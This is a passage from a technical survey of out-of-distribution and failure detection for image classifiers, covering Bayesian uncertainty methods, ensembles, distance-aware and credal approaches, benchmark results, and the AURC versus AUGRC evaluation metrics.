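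Later work often fine-tunes CLIP with a few images per class. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) did this with one or four ImageNet images per class and treated sketches, artistic renditions and difficult photographs of ImageNet classes as OOD. Its new logit-based score, LogitGap, improved several existing methods, but for some of them, more training images did not consistently improve detection. The suggested explanation is that fine-tuned CLIP generalises so well that it also makes confident predictions on the OOD images, which many users would want for an image such as a sketch of a dog.

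### What "unseen" means after pretraining

A classifier trained from scratch on cats and dogs has never seen an aeroplane. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, which certainly include aeroplanes, so for CLIP an aeroplane is only missing from the list of class names that someone supplied. Benchmarks usually call both cases OOD, although the tasks are quite different. The cat and dog classifier has to detect a kind of object it has no training data on, while CLIP can recognise the aeroplane and detect that it isn't on the list.

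Li and colleagues found a clear sign of this overlap when they compared 54 ImageNet classifiers. More accurate classifiers were generally better detectors. But among the best ones, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD, even though their accuracy was almost the same as the others'. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had been trained on the dataset that supplied the images they were meant to detect as out-of-distribution.

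This doesn't make the detectors less useful. If a food-recognition app rejects a selfie, it makes no difference to the user whether the model did so because faces were new to it or because it had been trained on millions of them, so a developer who expects only common objects should probably prefer a pretrained model. The overlap matters when people take a benchmark result as evidence that a model will detect something new, such as a product released after the pretraining data was collected.

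A better test would separate classes by date, as one benchmark for bacterial DNA does. Its known classes are bacteria discovered before 2011, and its test outliers are classes discovered after 2016. Fort and colleagues pretrained a transformer on unlabelled sequences from the known classes and from classes discovered between 2011 and 2016. The pretraining data included none of the test outliers. The AUROC for the later bacteria was 77%, compared with 65% for the earlier network. The new network also had a different architecture, so pretraining may not account for the whole improvement. But the result suggests that outside data can help with classes it doesn't contain, though less than it helps on CIFAR, where 77% would have been a poor score even in 2021.

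## The view that unfamiliar inputs show up as epistemic uncertainty

Bayesian researchers, who hold the fourth view, think the training data can show where a classifier's knowledge ends, so nobody would need to collect outside data. Many different networks fit the same photographs of cats and dogs equally well. Their predictions agree on the training images because they fit the same labels, but no label constrains what they predict for an aeroplane, so those predictions can differ. If they do, the disagreement marks the aeroplane as unfamiliar.

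Disagreement between networks could also help distinguish ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones, which a single softmax can't do. One network trained to tell cats from dogs might give 50% to each class both for a very dark photograph of a pet and for an aeroplane. If ten such networks all give 50% to each class for the dark photograph, the image itself is probably ambiguous. If five of them give the aeroplane 100% "cat" and the other five 100% "dog", the training data have not determined an answer.

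Some Bayesian models do behave this way. A *Gaussian process* assigns probabilities to whole functions, and its *kernel* k(x, x′) sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated before any data arrive. The common RBF kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2l²), depends only on the distance between the inputs, measured against a length scale l. With a prior variance of 1 and one noise-free training example, the variance at distance d from the example is

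1 − e^(−d²/l²)

This is 0 at the example, 0.63 at distance l and 0.98 at distance 2l. Uncertainty starts high everywhere and falls only near data. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), who criticize this view, describe this uncertainty in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* as roughly a constant minus the density of the training data. Early work raised similar hopes for neural networks. David MacKay found in 1992 that a Bayesian neural network's uncertainty was high in regions without training data, as Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig recall in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020).

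### Separating disagreement from ambiguity

The usual way to measure disagreement starts from *entropy*, H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes have equal shares. Suppose M models give an image the class probabilities p_1, …, p_M, and their average is p̄. Then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right, the *expected entropy*, is the average uncertainty of the individual models, which researchers read as aleatoric uncertainty. The second term, I, is the *mutual information* between the class and the choice of model. It measures how much we would learn about the class, on average, by finding out which model is right, so researchers read it as epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) notes that mutual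 information is a typical measure for Bayesian models, while work on ensembles often uses the variance of the predictions.

Here are three ensembles of two models each, with entropies in nats.

| First model | Second model | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

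The averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in the first two rows, so no score computed from the average can tell them apart. Mutual information can. It is zero for the ambiguous image and as high as it can be for the image on which the models contradict each other. (With M models it can't exceed log M, which is 0.693 for two.)

Suppose the image in the last row is an aeroplane. Both models give it 99% for the same class, so the mutual information is zero and the detector misses it. The total entropy is also low. This could easily happen with real networks, because training doesn't make them disagree on unfamiliar images, and every network that relies on features aeroplanes share with dogs will label the aeroplane a dog.

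### How to obtain several models

In Bayesian statistics, the models come from a *posterior distribution*. One starts with a *prior* p(w), which says how plausible each setting w of the network's weights is before seeing data, and multiplies it by the probability that those weights give to the training labels:

p(w | data) ∝ p(w) · Π_i p(y_i | x_i, w)

The prediction is then an average over all settings of the weights, in proportion to their posterior probability. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network with millions of weights, so practical methods approximate it with a few sampled models or a simpler distribution over the weights.

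*Deep ensembles* train several complete networks:

1. Give each network, often five of them, different random starting weights.
2. Train every network on the full training set, each with its own random order of images.
3. Run a new image through all of them, average the probabilities to classify it, and compute the mutual information to detect whether it is OOD.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative, although many researchers now treat the members as rough samples from a posterior. An ensemble of M networks takes M times as much computation as a single network, for both training and prediction.

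*Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one trained network. During training, dropout switches off a random selection of units at every step, and normally all the units are active again once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout continues to switch units off at random after training. The system runs the same image through the network perhaps 20 times, each time with different units missing, and treats the 20 outputs as the predictions of 20 models. This requires extra predictions but no extra training. The models also share one set of weights, so they may differ less than separately trained networks.

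The *Laplace approximation* starts from an ordinary trained network and estimates how far its weights could move without spoiling the fit:

1. Train the network in the usual way. Its weights are then roughly at a peak of the posterior.
2. Measure how sharply the log posterior curves downwards at this peak in every direction. These curvatures form a matrix, the Hessian.
3. Invert the matrix to get a covariance Σ, and replace the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights with this covariance.
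4. Sample weights from the Gaussian and average the resulting predictions, or use a formula that approximates the average.

For a single weight, a curvature of 4 gives a variance of 1/4 and a curvature of 0.01 gives a variance of 100, so a weight that the training data hardly constrain varies widely between samples. The full matrix is far too large for most networks. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian would have more than 100 trillion entries. One can simplify the matrix or apply the method only to the last layer, which has about 5,000 weights for CIFAR-10. Kristiadi and colleagues timed predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set at 1.2 seconds with the plain network, 1.7 with a last-layer approximation and 100 or more with approximations covering every layer.

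### Why ReLU networks become confident far from the data

The case for a Bayesian treatment became more concrete when *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a very common kind of network can be highly confident far from its training data, where it should be uncertain. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input x plus a constant, Vx + a.

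If we multiply every pixel value of an image x by a growing factor α, the point αx eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and never leaves it, because there are only finitely many regions. From then on, each logit is a constant plus a term proportional to α. Unless two classes have exactly the same slopes, the gap between the highest logit and the rest grows without limit, and the softmax probability of the top class approaches 100%. If the "dog" logit exceeds the "cat" logit by 3 at some point in this region and the gap grows in proportion to α, the probability of "dog" is 95% there and 99.99% three times as far out.

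Hein and colleagues show that this happens for almost every starting image, provided that no two classes share the same slopes in any region. They consider such a match hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. Dividing the logits by a temperature, as ODIN does, only moves the effect farther from the training data. In RBF networks, by contrast, the logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples, so every logit is close to zero far from those examples and the classes get nearly equal probabilities.

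The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded, so it does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues note. The theorem also doesn't rule out ensembles. For large enough inputs, every member assigns nearly 100% probability to one class, so the ensemble falls in the second row of the table above if the members pick different classes and in the third row if they agree.

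Kristiadi and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which is to treat only the last layer as Bayesian. For a classifier with two classes, let μ be the trained weights of that layer, Σ their covariance from the Laplace approximation, and φ the image's features. An approximate formula divides the usual logit by a factor that grows with the uncertainty:

z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

The probability of the predicted class is the logistic function of |z|. If the features grow by a factor of α, the numerator of z grows by the same factor. For large α, the denominator also grows in proportion to α, so z levels off.

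In this setting, the aeroplane's logits of 1 and 4 reduce to a single logit of 3, which gives "dog" a probability of 95%. Suppose that the variance of this logit, φᵀΣφ, is 9. Then z is 1.41 and the probability falls to 80%. If the feature vector φ becomes 100 times longer, the plain network's probability rises to practically 100%, while the Bayesian network's levels off at 83%.

So the Bayesian last layer limits the confidence but doesn't necessarily bring it down to 50%. In this example, the distant point gets a slightly higher probability than the nearby one. The limit depends on Σ, which depends partly on the width of the prior. Kristiadi and colleagues tuned that width to get low confidence on images of uniform noise, so the tested method did use a kind of OOD data. The theorem covers only two classes, and they checked the multi-class case by experiment.

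The table gives AUROC for the plain network and for the Bayesian last layer. The noise consists of random images multiplied by 2,000, so a camera could no longer record them.

| ID dataset | OOD data | Plain network | Bayesian last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 95.8% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes (LSUN) | 91.9% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaled noise | 10.9% | 100.0% |
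| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Scaled noise | 2.8% | 99.9% |
| MNIST | Scaled noise | 0.1% | 9.6% |

For the CIFAR networks, the remedy almost completely solves the problem the theorem describes, but it improves detection of real images by at most two points. On MNIST it fails even on noise, while an approximation covering all the layers reaches 97.3%. Non-Bayesian methods can also limit confidence. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to a network with a single set of weights, and proves that in a ReLU network this class dominates the known ones as the input moves away from the training data.

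### Single networks that preserve distance

Like a post-hoc score, a Bayesian last layer can't separate an aeroplane from a dog if the network gives both the same features, because those features are its only input. *Distance-aware* networks therefore restrict the earlier layers so that images that differ also have different features.

The restriction relies on the residual blocks that make up a ResNet. Each block computes x + g(x), where g is a small stack of layers. Suppose training keeps g from stretching any distance by more than a factor c, with c below 1. For two inputs a distance D apart, the values of g then differ by at most cD, so the block's outputs are between (1 − c)D and (1 + c)D apart. The lower limit prevents the block from mapping two different inputs to the same output, and the upper limit prevents it from exaggerating trivial differences. *Spectral normalisation* enforces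 the restriction by scaling down a layer's weights whenever the layer could stretch some direction too much.

Jeremiah Liu and colleagues introduced the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) in 2020. It combines spectral normalisation with an approximate Gaussian process, which replaces the usual linear last layer. The Gaussian process uses an RBF kernel on the features, so the variance of the logits grows with distance from the training features. As the variance grows, the classifier moves its class probabilities closer to equal.

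*DDU* (deep deterministic uncertainty) keeps the softmax layer unchanged. After training the network with the same restriction, it fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and uses their combined density to measure epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of the softmax measures aleatoric uncertainty. DDU is similar to the Mahalanobis detector, but it uses a separate covariance for each class and a network trained to keep its features informative. Both methods need one network and one pass per image, so they require much less computation than an ensemble.

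The guarantee becomes weak in deep networks because the limits multiply. With c = 0.5, four blocks could shrink a distance to a sixteenth, and sixteen blocks could shrink it to about 1/65,000. The restriction also preserves distances between images' pixel values, which are a poor guide to whether two photographs show the same kind of object. Moving a dog a few pixels sideways may change more pixel values than replacing a small part of the image with something unfamiliar. A useful classifier has to ignore many differences like the dog's position, and the restriction limits how thoroughly it can do so.

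### Evidence and sets of probabilities

*Evidential networks* are designed to estimate second-order uncertainty with a single network. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e_k for each class k instead of a probability. The values α_k = e_k + 1 are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible class probabilities. With S = Σ_k α_k, the expected probability of class k is α_k/S, and K/S, where K is the number of classes, increases as the total evidence decreases.

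| Evidence for cat, dog | Expected probabilities | K/S |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 50%, 50% | 1 |
| 49, 49 | 50%, 50% | 0.02 |
| 1, 37 | 5%, 95% | 0.05 |

An unfamiliar image should get the first output and an ambiguous photograph the second. But training labels give only the class of each image, not how much evidence the network should produce for an aeroplane, so a network that responds to the aeroplane's dog-like features could give the third output. *PostNet* is designed to avoid this by making the evidence depend on the density of the image's features, which it estimates with a normalising flow, so it relies on the same kind of density estimate as the second view.

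Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, define a *credal set* as a closed and convex set of probability distributions that are plausible given the evidence. The set doesn't assign probabilities to the distributions in it. A common way to specify a credal set is to give each class a probability interval, such as 40% to 90% for "dog". The width of the interval expresses epistemic uncertainty.

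The *credal wrapper* builds such intervals from an ensemble by taking the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class. Another approach keeps every model whose likelihood on the training data is at least a chosen fraction of the best model's, and takes the extremes of their predictions. Manchingal trains a *random-set neural network*, which can assign belief to groups of classes. If it assigns 0.2 to "cat", 0.5 to "dog" and 0.3 to "cat or dog", the probability of "dog" lies between 0.5 and 0.8.

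Intervals based on several models have the same blind spot as mutual information. Two members that both give an aeroplane 99% "dog" produce an interval of zero width. Löhr and colleagues address this by making the width depend on how many similar training images there are. Each training image counts towards the evidence with a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how close its features are to those of the new image. The total evidence e(x) is the sum of the weights, and the shares of the classes in this sum give an estimate p̂. The credal set contains every distribution p for which

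KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ log(1/α) / e(x)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p is from the estimate p̂, and α is a plausibility level that the user chooses. Suppose p̂ gives "dog" 90% and α is 0.5. The interval for "dog" runs from 86% to 93% with evidence equivalent to 100 identical training images, and from 34% to almost 100% with evidence equivalent to a single image.

This widens the interval for an aeroplane even if every model labels it a dog, but only if the aeroplane's features are unusual. The evidence is a kernel estimate of density in feature space, similar to what a nearest-neighbour detector computes. The method's ability to detect novelty therefore comes from the first two views.

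### How much depends on the prior

Poor results from dropout or the Laplace approximation might only mean that these methods approximate a Bayesian posterior poorly. D'Angelo and Henning argue that the exact posterior wouldn't necessarily detect OOD inputs either. In their view, Bayesian inference and OOD detection have no intrinsic connection.

Their simplest argument uses a model that can represent just two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. The data come from g. Suppose that g gives each observed label a probability of 90% and h gives it 10%. After ten images, the odds in favour of g are 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to one, if the two started out equally plausible. The model has then lost practically all its epistemic uncertainty, both near the training images and everywhere else. It has no more doubt about an aeroplane than about a cat. (A similar collapse onto one function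 is possible in richer models with enough data.)

This example matters even for neural networks, which can represent a vast number of functions, because what remains undecided after training depends on which functions were plausible under the prior. A network's prior over functions comes from its architecture and the prior on its weights, and people usually choose both for reasons other than specifying which functions are plausible.

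D'Angelo and Henning tested this without approximation by using infinitely wide networks, which under suitable priors become Gaussian processes with a kernel that depends on the architecture. A ReLU network's kernel lacks the two properties that make the RBF kernel useful for detection, which are behaving like a measure of distance and giving every input the same prior variance. Its prior variance at an input x grows with ‖x‖², so an input of all zeros starts with the lowest uncertainty, and training can only reduce that uncertainty further, whatever the training data. On small artificial datasets, they found similar patterns in networks of ordinary width using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way to sample from the posterior.

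They also trained infinitely wide ReLU networks to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits, using 1,000 training images per pair. The most uncertain test digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain clothing image from FashionMNIST. This shows that the two ranges overlap, not that clothing usually has lower uncertainty than digits. The points of lowest uncertainty were not necessarily images of digits.

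The prior on the weights matters too. In a one-dimensional example, the same network fitted the data well under two different priors, but its uncertainty away from the data was very different. Accuracy on ordinary test data can't show which prior is better for detecting OOD inputs.

Supporters of the fourth view can reply that one should choose a suitable prior. D'Angelo and Henning agree that this is possible. They show that networks with cosine activations or RBF units can have kernels close to the RBF kernel, and in their small regression problems, the uncertainty of these networks rose away from the data as intended. SNGP can be seen as a practical version of this approach, since it applies an RBF kernel to learned features.

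Other methods specify a prior over functions directly and then look for weights that reproduce it. The *ridgelet prior*, for example, can make a network imitate a chosen Gaussian process. But these methods require choosing a region of inputs in which to enforce the match. In an illustration with a network 3,000 units wide, the functions resembled those of the Gaussian process only inside that region. Controlling the uncertainty on unfamiliar images would therefore require specifying in advance where in the input space they will lie, which D'Angelo and Henning compare to training on OOD data.

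A prior that is good for detection may also be bad for prediction. D'Angelo and Henning fitted two Gaussian processes to periodic data, one with an RBF kernel and one with a kernel that assumes periodicity. The periodic kernel had about half the error on held-out data (0.014 against 0.029) because its assumption was true. But it also continued the pattern confidently beyond the data, so its uncertainty no longer showed where the data ended. That confidence is justified if the pattern does continue. The same conflict arises with covariate shift. If a prior lets a classifier trained only on photographs recognise dogs in drawings, it must also make the classifier less uncertain about drawings.

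The objection seems to refute the claim that epistemic uncertainty automatically reveals OOD inputs. How much it matters for large classifiers is less clear, because the experiments used toy problems and digits. D'Angelo and Henning acknowledge that even the RBF kernel's link to density weakens in high dimensions. They propose generating inputs with low uncertainty and checking whether these resemble the training data, which doesn't require choosing OOD datasets.

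### Results of the different methods

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues wrote in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that there was still no rigorous large-scale comparison of these methods on shifted data. They compared Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods, measuring how dataset shift affected accuracy and *calibration*, which is whether predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Both measures apply to images that still have a correct label. A pet classifier has no correct label for an aeroplane, so calibration in this sense doesn't show whether the classifier can detect one as unfamiliar. D'Angelo and Henning conclude from experiments up to 2021 that Bayesian networks were often only marginally better at OOD detection than networks without epistemic uncertainty.

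Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) have since compared 23 methods in the benchmark for their software package, *probly*. They used a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, and scored images by each method's own measure of epistemic uncertainty. The table gives selected AUROCs for near-OOD and far-OOD images, averaged over three runs. CreRL is the credal method that keeps every sufficiently likely model, and temperature scaling adjusts the softmax of an ordinary network by a single constant.

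| Method | ImageNet, near / far | CIFAR-10, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 77.7 / 77.9 | 87.2 / 91.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 78.8 / 80.3 | 87.4 / 91.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 77.3 / 78.0 | 83.8 / 89.4 |
| Laplace approximation | 78.5 / 82.1 | 86.8 / 90.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 78.3 / 82.0 | 90.1 / 92.8 |
| SNGP | 75.2 / 76.7 | 84.7 / 88.4 |
| DDU | 68.1 / 79.8 | 89.9 / 93.5 |
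| Evidential network | 73.5 / 74.3 | 86.1 / 89.0 |
| PostNet | 54.7 / 56.4 | 83.7 / 88.7 |
| Credal wrapper | 80.0 / 82.8 | 91.8 / 95.2 |
| CreRL | 80.6 / 82.7 | 91.7 / 95.1 |

Disagreement among models helps somewhat to detect unfamiliar inputs. Deep ensembles beat the single network in all four columns, and the two credal methods beat it by more. But the gains range from about half a point to five points and require several models. On near-OOD images from ImageNet, adjusting one constant helped slightly more than training an ensemble.

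The ImageNet networks all started from the same published weights, so they had less freedom to differ than networks trained from scratch. This may have reduced the ensemble's advantage on near-OOD images, which was 0.6 points on ImageNet, compared with 2.9 on CIFAR-10.

The methods that need less computation did worse. Dropout was no better than the ordinary network on ImageNet and worse on CIFAR-10, and SNGP was worse on both. DDU was among the better methods on CIFAR-10 but did much worse than the others on near-OOD images from ImageNet. Evidential networks consistently did worse than the baseline, which Hofman and colleagues take as support for earlier criticism that they don't represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

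Post-hoc detectors seem to do better than the ensemble here on far-OOD images. A nearest-neighbour detector reached 90% in Zhang and colleagues' tests of a ResNet-50, while the ensemble reached 82%. The two studies used different training procedures and slightly different far-OOD datasets, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Ensembles have done much worse on a related task, finding obstacles on a road pixel by pixel. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) compares methods by the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits this task because obstacles occupy few pixels. On one benchmark, the maximum softmax probability scored 15.7%, Monte Carlo dropout 4.9% and an ensemble 1.1%. On another, dropout scored 36.8%, the maximum softmax probability 30.1% and the ensemble 2.9%. The methods don't all use the same network, so the scores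 may reflect differences between the networks as much as differences between the uncertainty measures.

Shoeb and colleagues also ran a more controlled test without an ensemble. They scored pixels by the entropy of a single softmax, using a DINOv2 encoder, and got 42.7% on the first benchmark and 36.9% on the second. With outlier exposure, the same kind of score reached 81.5% and 85.4%.

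## The view that the target should be the classifier's errors

The other four views share the goal of recognising unfamiliar images but differ on how to do it. According to the fifth view, a detector should instead flag the images that the classifier gets wrong, whether or not they are unfamiliar. This task is called *failure detection*.

The best argument for this view comes from researchers' stated goals. Jaeger and colleagues point out that papers on OOD detection, misclassification detection, selective classification and predictive uncertainty tend to open with the same warning. Classifiers "may silently fail when the test data distribution differs from the training data", so medicine and driving need a way to catch wrong predictions. But the OOD papers instead test whether a detector can tell that an image came from another dataset, and the correct answer to that doesn't depend on what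 the classifier predicted.

Guérin and colleagues call OOD detection a proxy task and trace it to the belief that a network has learned exactly what its training data contain. A proxy makes sense when the real task is hard to measure, but benchmark images have labels, so anyone can check which of the classifier's answers are wrong.

Ordinary errors can also be far more common than new classes. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note that most images a deployed system receives belong to classes it knows. If one image in a thousand shows a new class and the classifier gets 6% of the others wrong, it makes about 60 ordinary errors for each error caused by a new class.

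### The scope of a model

Guérin and colleagues define a model's *scope* as the set of inputs it gets right. If f(x) is the classifier's answer for input x and Ω(x) is the correct answer, the scope is

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

A perfect failure detector accepts every image in this set and rejects all others. A perfect OOD detector accepts every ID image and rejects all others, which can go wrong in two ways.

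The classifier may be right about an OOD image. For example, Guérin and colleagues' classifier still got 80.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images right when their brightness was doubled. If a benchmark counts these images as OOD, a perfect OOD detector rejects about four correct answers for every wrong one. The system then answers less often than it would with a perfect failure detector, and is no safer.

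The other is that the classifier may be wrong about an ID image. The same network misclassified 6.3% of the original test images, and a perfect OOD detector would accept all of those misclassified images, which makes the system less safe.

The first mismatch can't occur with new classes. The pet classifier can't label an aeroplane correctly, so rejecting one never loses a correct prediction. The second mismatch can still occur, and in most of Guérin and colleagues' tests with new classes, a perfect OOD detector would have missed more than 7% of the errors. The choice between the two targets therefore matters most under covariate shift, where the classifier may be right about many of the images that an OOD detector is supposed to reject.

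### Three pitfalls and three requirements

Jaeger and colleagues identify three pitfalls in how researchers test detectors, and derive a requirement from each.

The first pitfall is that the four communities use incompatible measures. Studies of misclassification detection usually report the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, but some methods also change the classifier, and with it the set of errors to detect. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right, and its confidence separates right from wrong with an AUROC of 80%. A new training method then causes ten more errors, all with very low confidence. Those errors are easy to detect, so the AUROC rises to about 90% even though the classifier now makes twice as many mistakes. In research on predictive uncertainty, the usual measures mix the ranking of predictions with their calibration, and they apply only to class probabilities,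 which excludes scores such as the Mahalanobis distance. Jaeger and colleagues therefore require a single measure that works for any score and accounts for the score's effect on the classifier.

The second pitfall is that tests leave out most causes of error. Tests of misclassification detection and OOD detection usually don't include an ape of a species missing from the training data, a scan from another hospital's machine or a blurred photograph. Jaeger and colleagues find the term "near-OOD" misleading because these images are closer to the training data than the ones it describes. They require tests on a varied set of realistic shifts.

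The third pitfall is the gap between the stated purpose and the test. Jaeger and colleagues require the test to use a particular classifier's errors only if the purpose is to catch those errors. They accept that an "outlier" label can be the natural target in anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier and no labels.

They also make an exception for tests with new classes, where they leave out the ID images that the classifier gets wrong. Ordinary OOD benchmarks reward a detector for accepting these images, which seems perverse, but penalising the detector for accepting them would make the test less about new classes. With these images left out, the detector has to separate new classes from correctly classified ID images. This is close to ordinary OOD detection, so the proposed reform is modest in this case.

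### Coverage and selective risk

A system that may decline to answer has two quantities to balance. *Coverage* is the share of inputs it accepts, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those it accepts. With N inputs, a confidence score g and a threshold τ,

coverage(τ) = (number of inputs with g(x) ≥ τ) / N

selective risk(τ) = (number of errors with g(x) ≥ τ) / (number of inputs with g(x) ≥ τ)

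A system can usually lower its risk by accepting fewer inputs, and the *risk–coverage curve* plots this trade-off for every threshold. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits the curve to work by El-Yaniv and others in 2010. The area under the curve (*AURC*) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

For example, a classifier might make five predictions, of which the third and fifth most confident are wrong. Lowering the confidence threshold accepts the five predictions one at a time.

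| Accepted | Newest answer | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Right | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Wrong | 60% | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Right | 80% | 1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | Wrong | 100% | 2 | 2/5 |

The AURC is the mean of the five risks, 0.197. Some implementations join the points with straight lines instead of averaging them, which gives a slightly different figure. A perfect ranking would put both errors last, giving risks of 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 2/5 and an AURC of 0.13. The AURC can't reach zero because the classifier still makes two errors.

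Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure for failure detection because it reflects both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking. A method can improve AURC either by preventing errors or by detecting them.

### Why AURC needed correcting

Two years later, a group that included Jaeger and two of his co-authors showed that this measure, AURC, gives far too much weight to errors made with high confidence (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*). If the most confident prediction is wrong, the error counts towards the risk at every threshold, including the strictest ones, where it is divided by only one or two accepted predictions. With five predictions ranked by confidence, an error in first place adds 0.46 to the AURC, compared with 0.26 in second place, 0.09 in fourth and 0.04 in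 fifth.

Their correction divides the number of accepted errors by all N inputs instead of only the accepted ones. The result is the *generalised risk*, the probability that a prediction is both wrong and accepted. In the example, it takes the values 0, 0, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5, with a mean of 0.16. Each place that an error moves up the ranking now adds the same amount, 0.04, to the mean. The area under the generalised risk curve is the *AUGRC*.

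Because of this flaw, a system that is worse in every respect can get a better AURC. Suppose two systems each rank ten predictions. System A makes two errors, ranked first and tenth, and System B makes three, ranked fourth, fifth and sixth.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| AUROC for right against wrong | 50% | 43% |
| Mean selective risk (AURC) | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Mean generalised risk | 0.11 | 0.18 |

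System B is less accurate and is worse at ranking its errors, yet it has the better AURC. The generalised risk orders the two systems correctly.

Traub and colleagues found a real case on CIFAR-10 in which the less accurate of two systems had the better AURC, even though its ranking was also worse. The more accurate system made 446 errors, but a handful made with very high confidence largely determined its AURC. The images behind those few errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may partly measure labelling mistakes. When they compared 13 confidence scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the three best methods on five of six datasets.

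AUGRC depends only on the accuracy (acc) and on the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

The second term remains even with a perfect ranking. For the five predictions, the AUROC is 5/6 and the accuracy 0.6, so the formula gives 0.12. This differs from the mean of 0.16 because the formula joins the points of the curve with straight lines, and the difference disappears in large test sets. The training method that added ten easily detected errors raised the AUROC from 80% to 90%, but under the formula its AUGRC worsened from 0.023 to 0.036.

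Selective risk is still the right measure at a fixed threshold. A patient whose scan the system has accepted wants to know how often accepted scans lead to a wrong diagnosis, and rejected scans don't affect that rate. Traub and colleagues object only to averaging selective risk over all thresholds to compare methods.

### Learning to predict errors

If errors are the target, one can train a network to predict them. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) note in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* that the maximum softmax probability is often high even when the answer is wrong. They instead propose the *true class probability*, the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class.

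If the pet classifier gives a dark photograph 30% for cat and 70% for dog, the maximum probability is 70% whichever animal the photograph shows. The true class probability is 70% if the animal is a dog and 30% if it is a cat, so it is low when the classifier is wrong. With K classes, the answer must be right if the true class probability is above 1/2 and wrong if it is below 1/K. Between these limits, the answer can be right or wrong. For example, if the correct class gets 40%, the answer is right when two other classes get 30% each and wrong when one other class gets 60%.

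Nobody knows the correct class of a new image, so Corbière and colleagues train a second network, *ConfidNet*, to estimate this probability:

1. Train the classifier in the usual way, then freeze it.
2. Feed its features into a small network of five layers that outputs a number ĉ(x) between 0 and 1.
3. Train the small network on the training images to minimise the average of (ĉ(x) − p_y(x))², where p_y(x) is the probability that the classifier gave the correct class y.
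4. Make a copy of the layers that compute the features and fine-tune it for ConfidNet. The original classifier stays the same, so its answers don't change.

On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 91.5% to 92.1%, which only equalled Monte Carlo dropout. But its area under the precision-recall curve for errors was 49.9%, against 46.4% for dropout and 45.4% for the softmax. The largest gain in this second measure was from 37.7% to 57.4%, with a very small network for handwritten digits. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), a follow-up, reports that making ConfidNet deeper did not help.

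ConfidNet's gains may be limited because it learns from the same images and labels as the classifier. It can find errors only to the extent that the classifier has failed to use the information in them. With two classes, for example, a ConfidNet that reliably recognised errors would also reveal the correct answers, since the other class would have to be right.

Predicting a classifier's errors is harder when there are few errors to learn from. Corbière and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier was right on 96% of its training images but only 66% of held-out ones, so the training set contained few examples of the mistakes it would later make. Training ConfidNet on a held-out tenth of the data helped very slightly on CIFAR-100 and hurt on the other datasets, because a small set contains few errors too. The shortage may also explain why estimating the true class probability worked better on CIFAR-10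 than training directly on "right" and "wrong" labels, since a correct answer with a probability of 55% still provides some information about what a near miss looks like.

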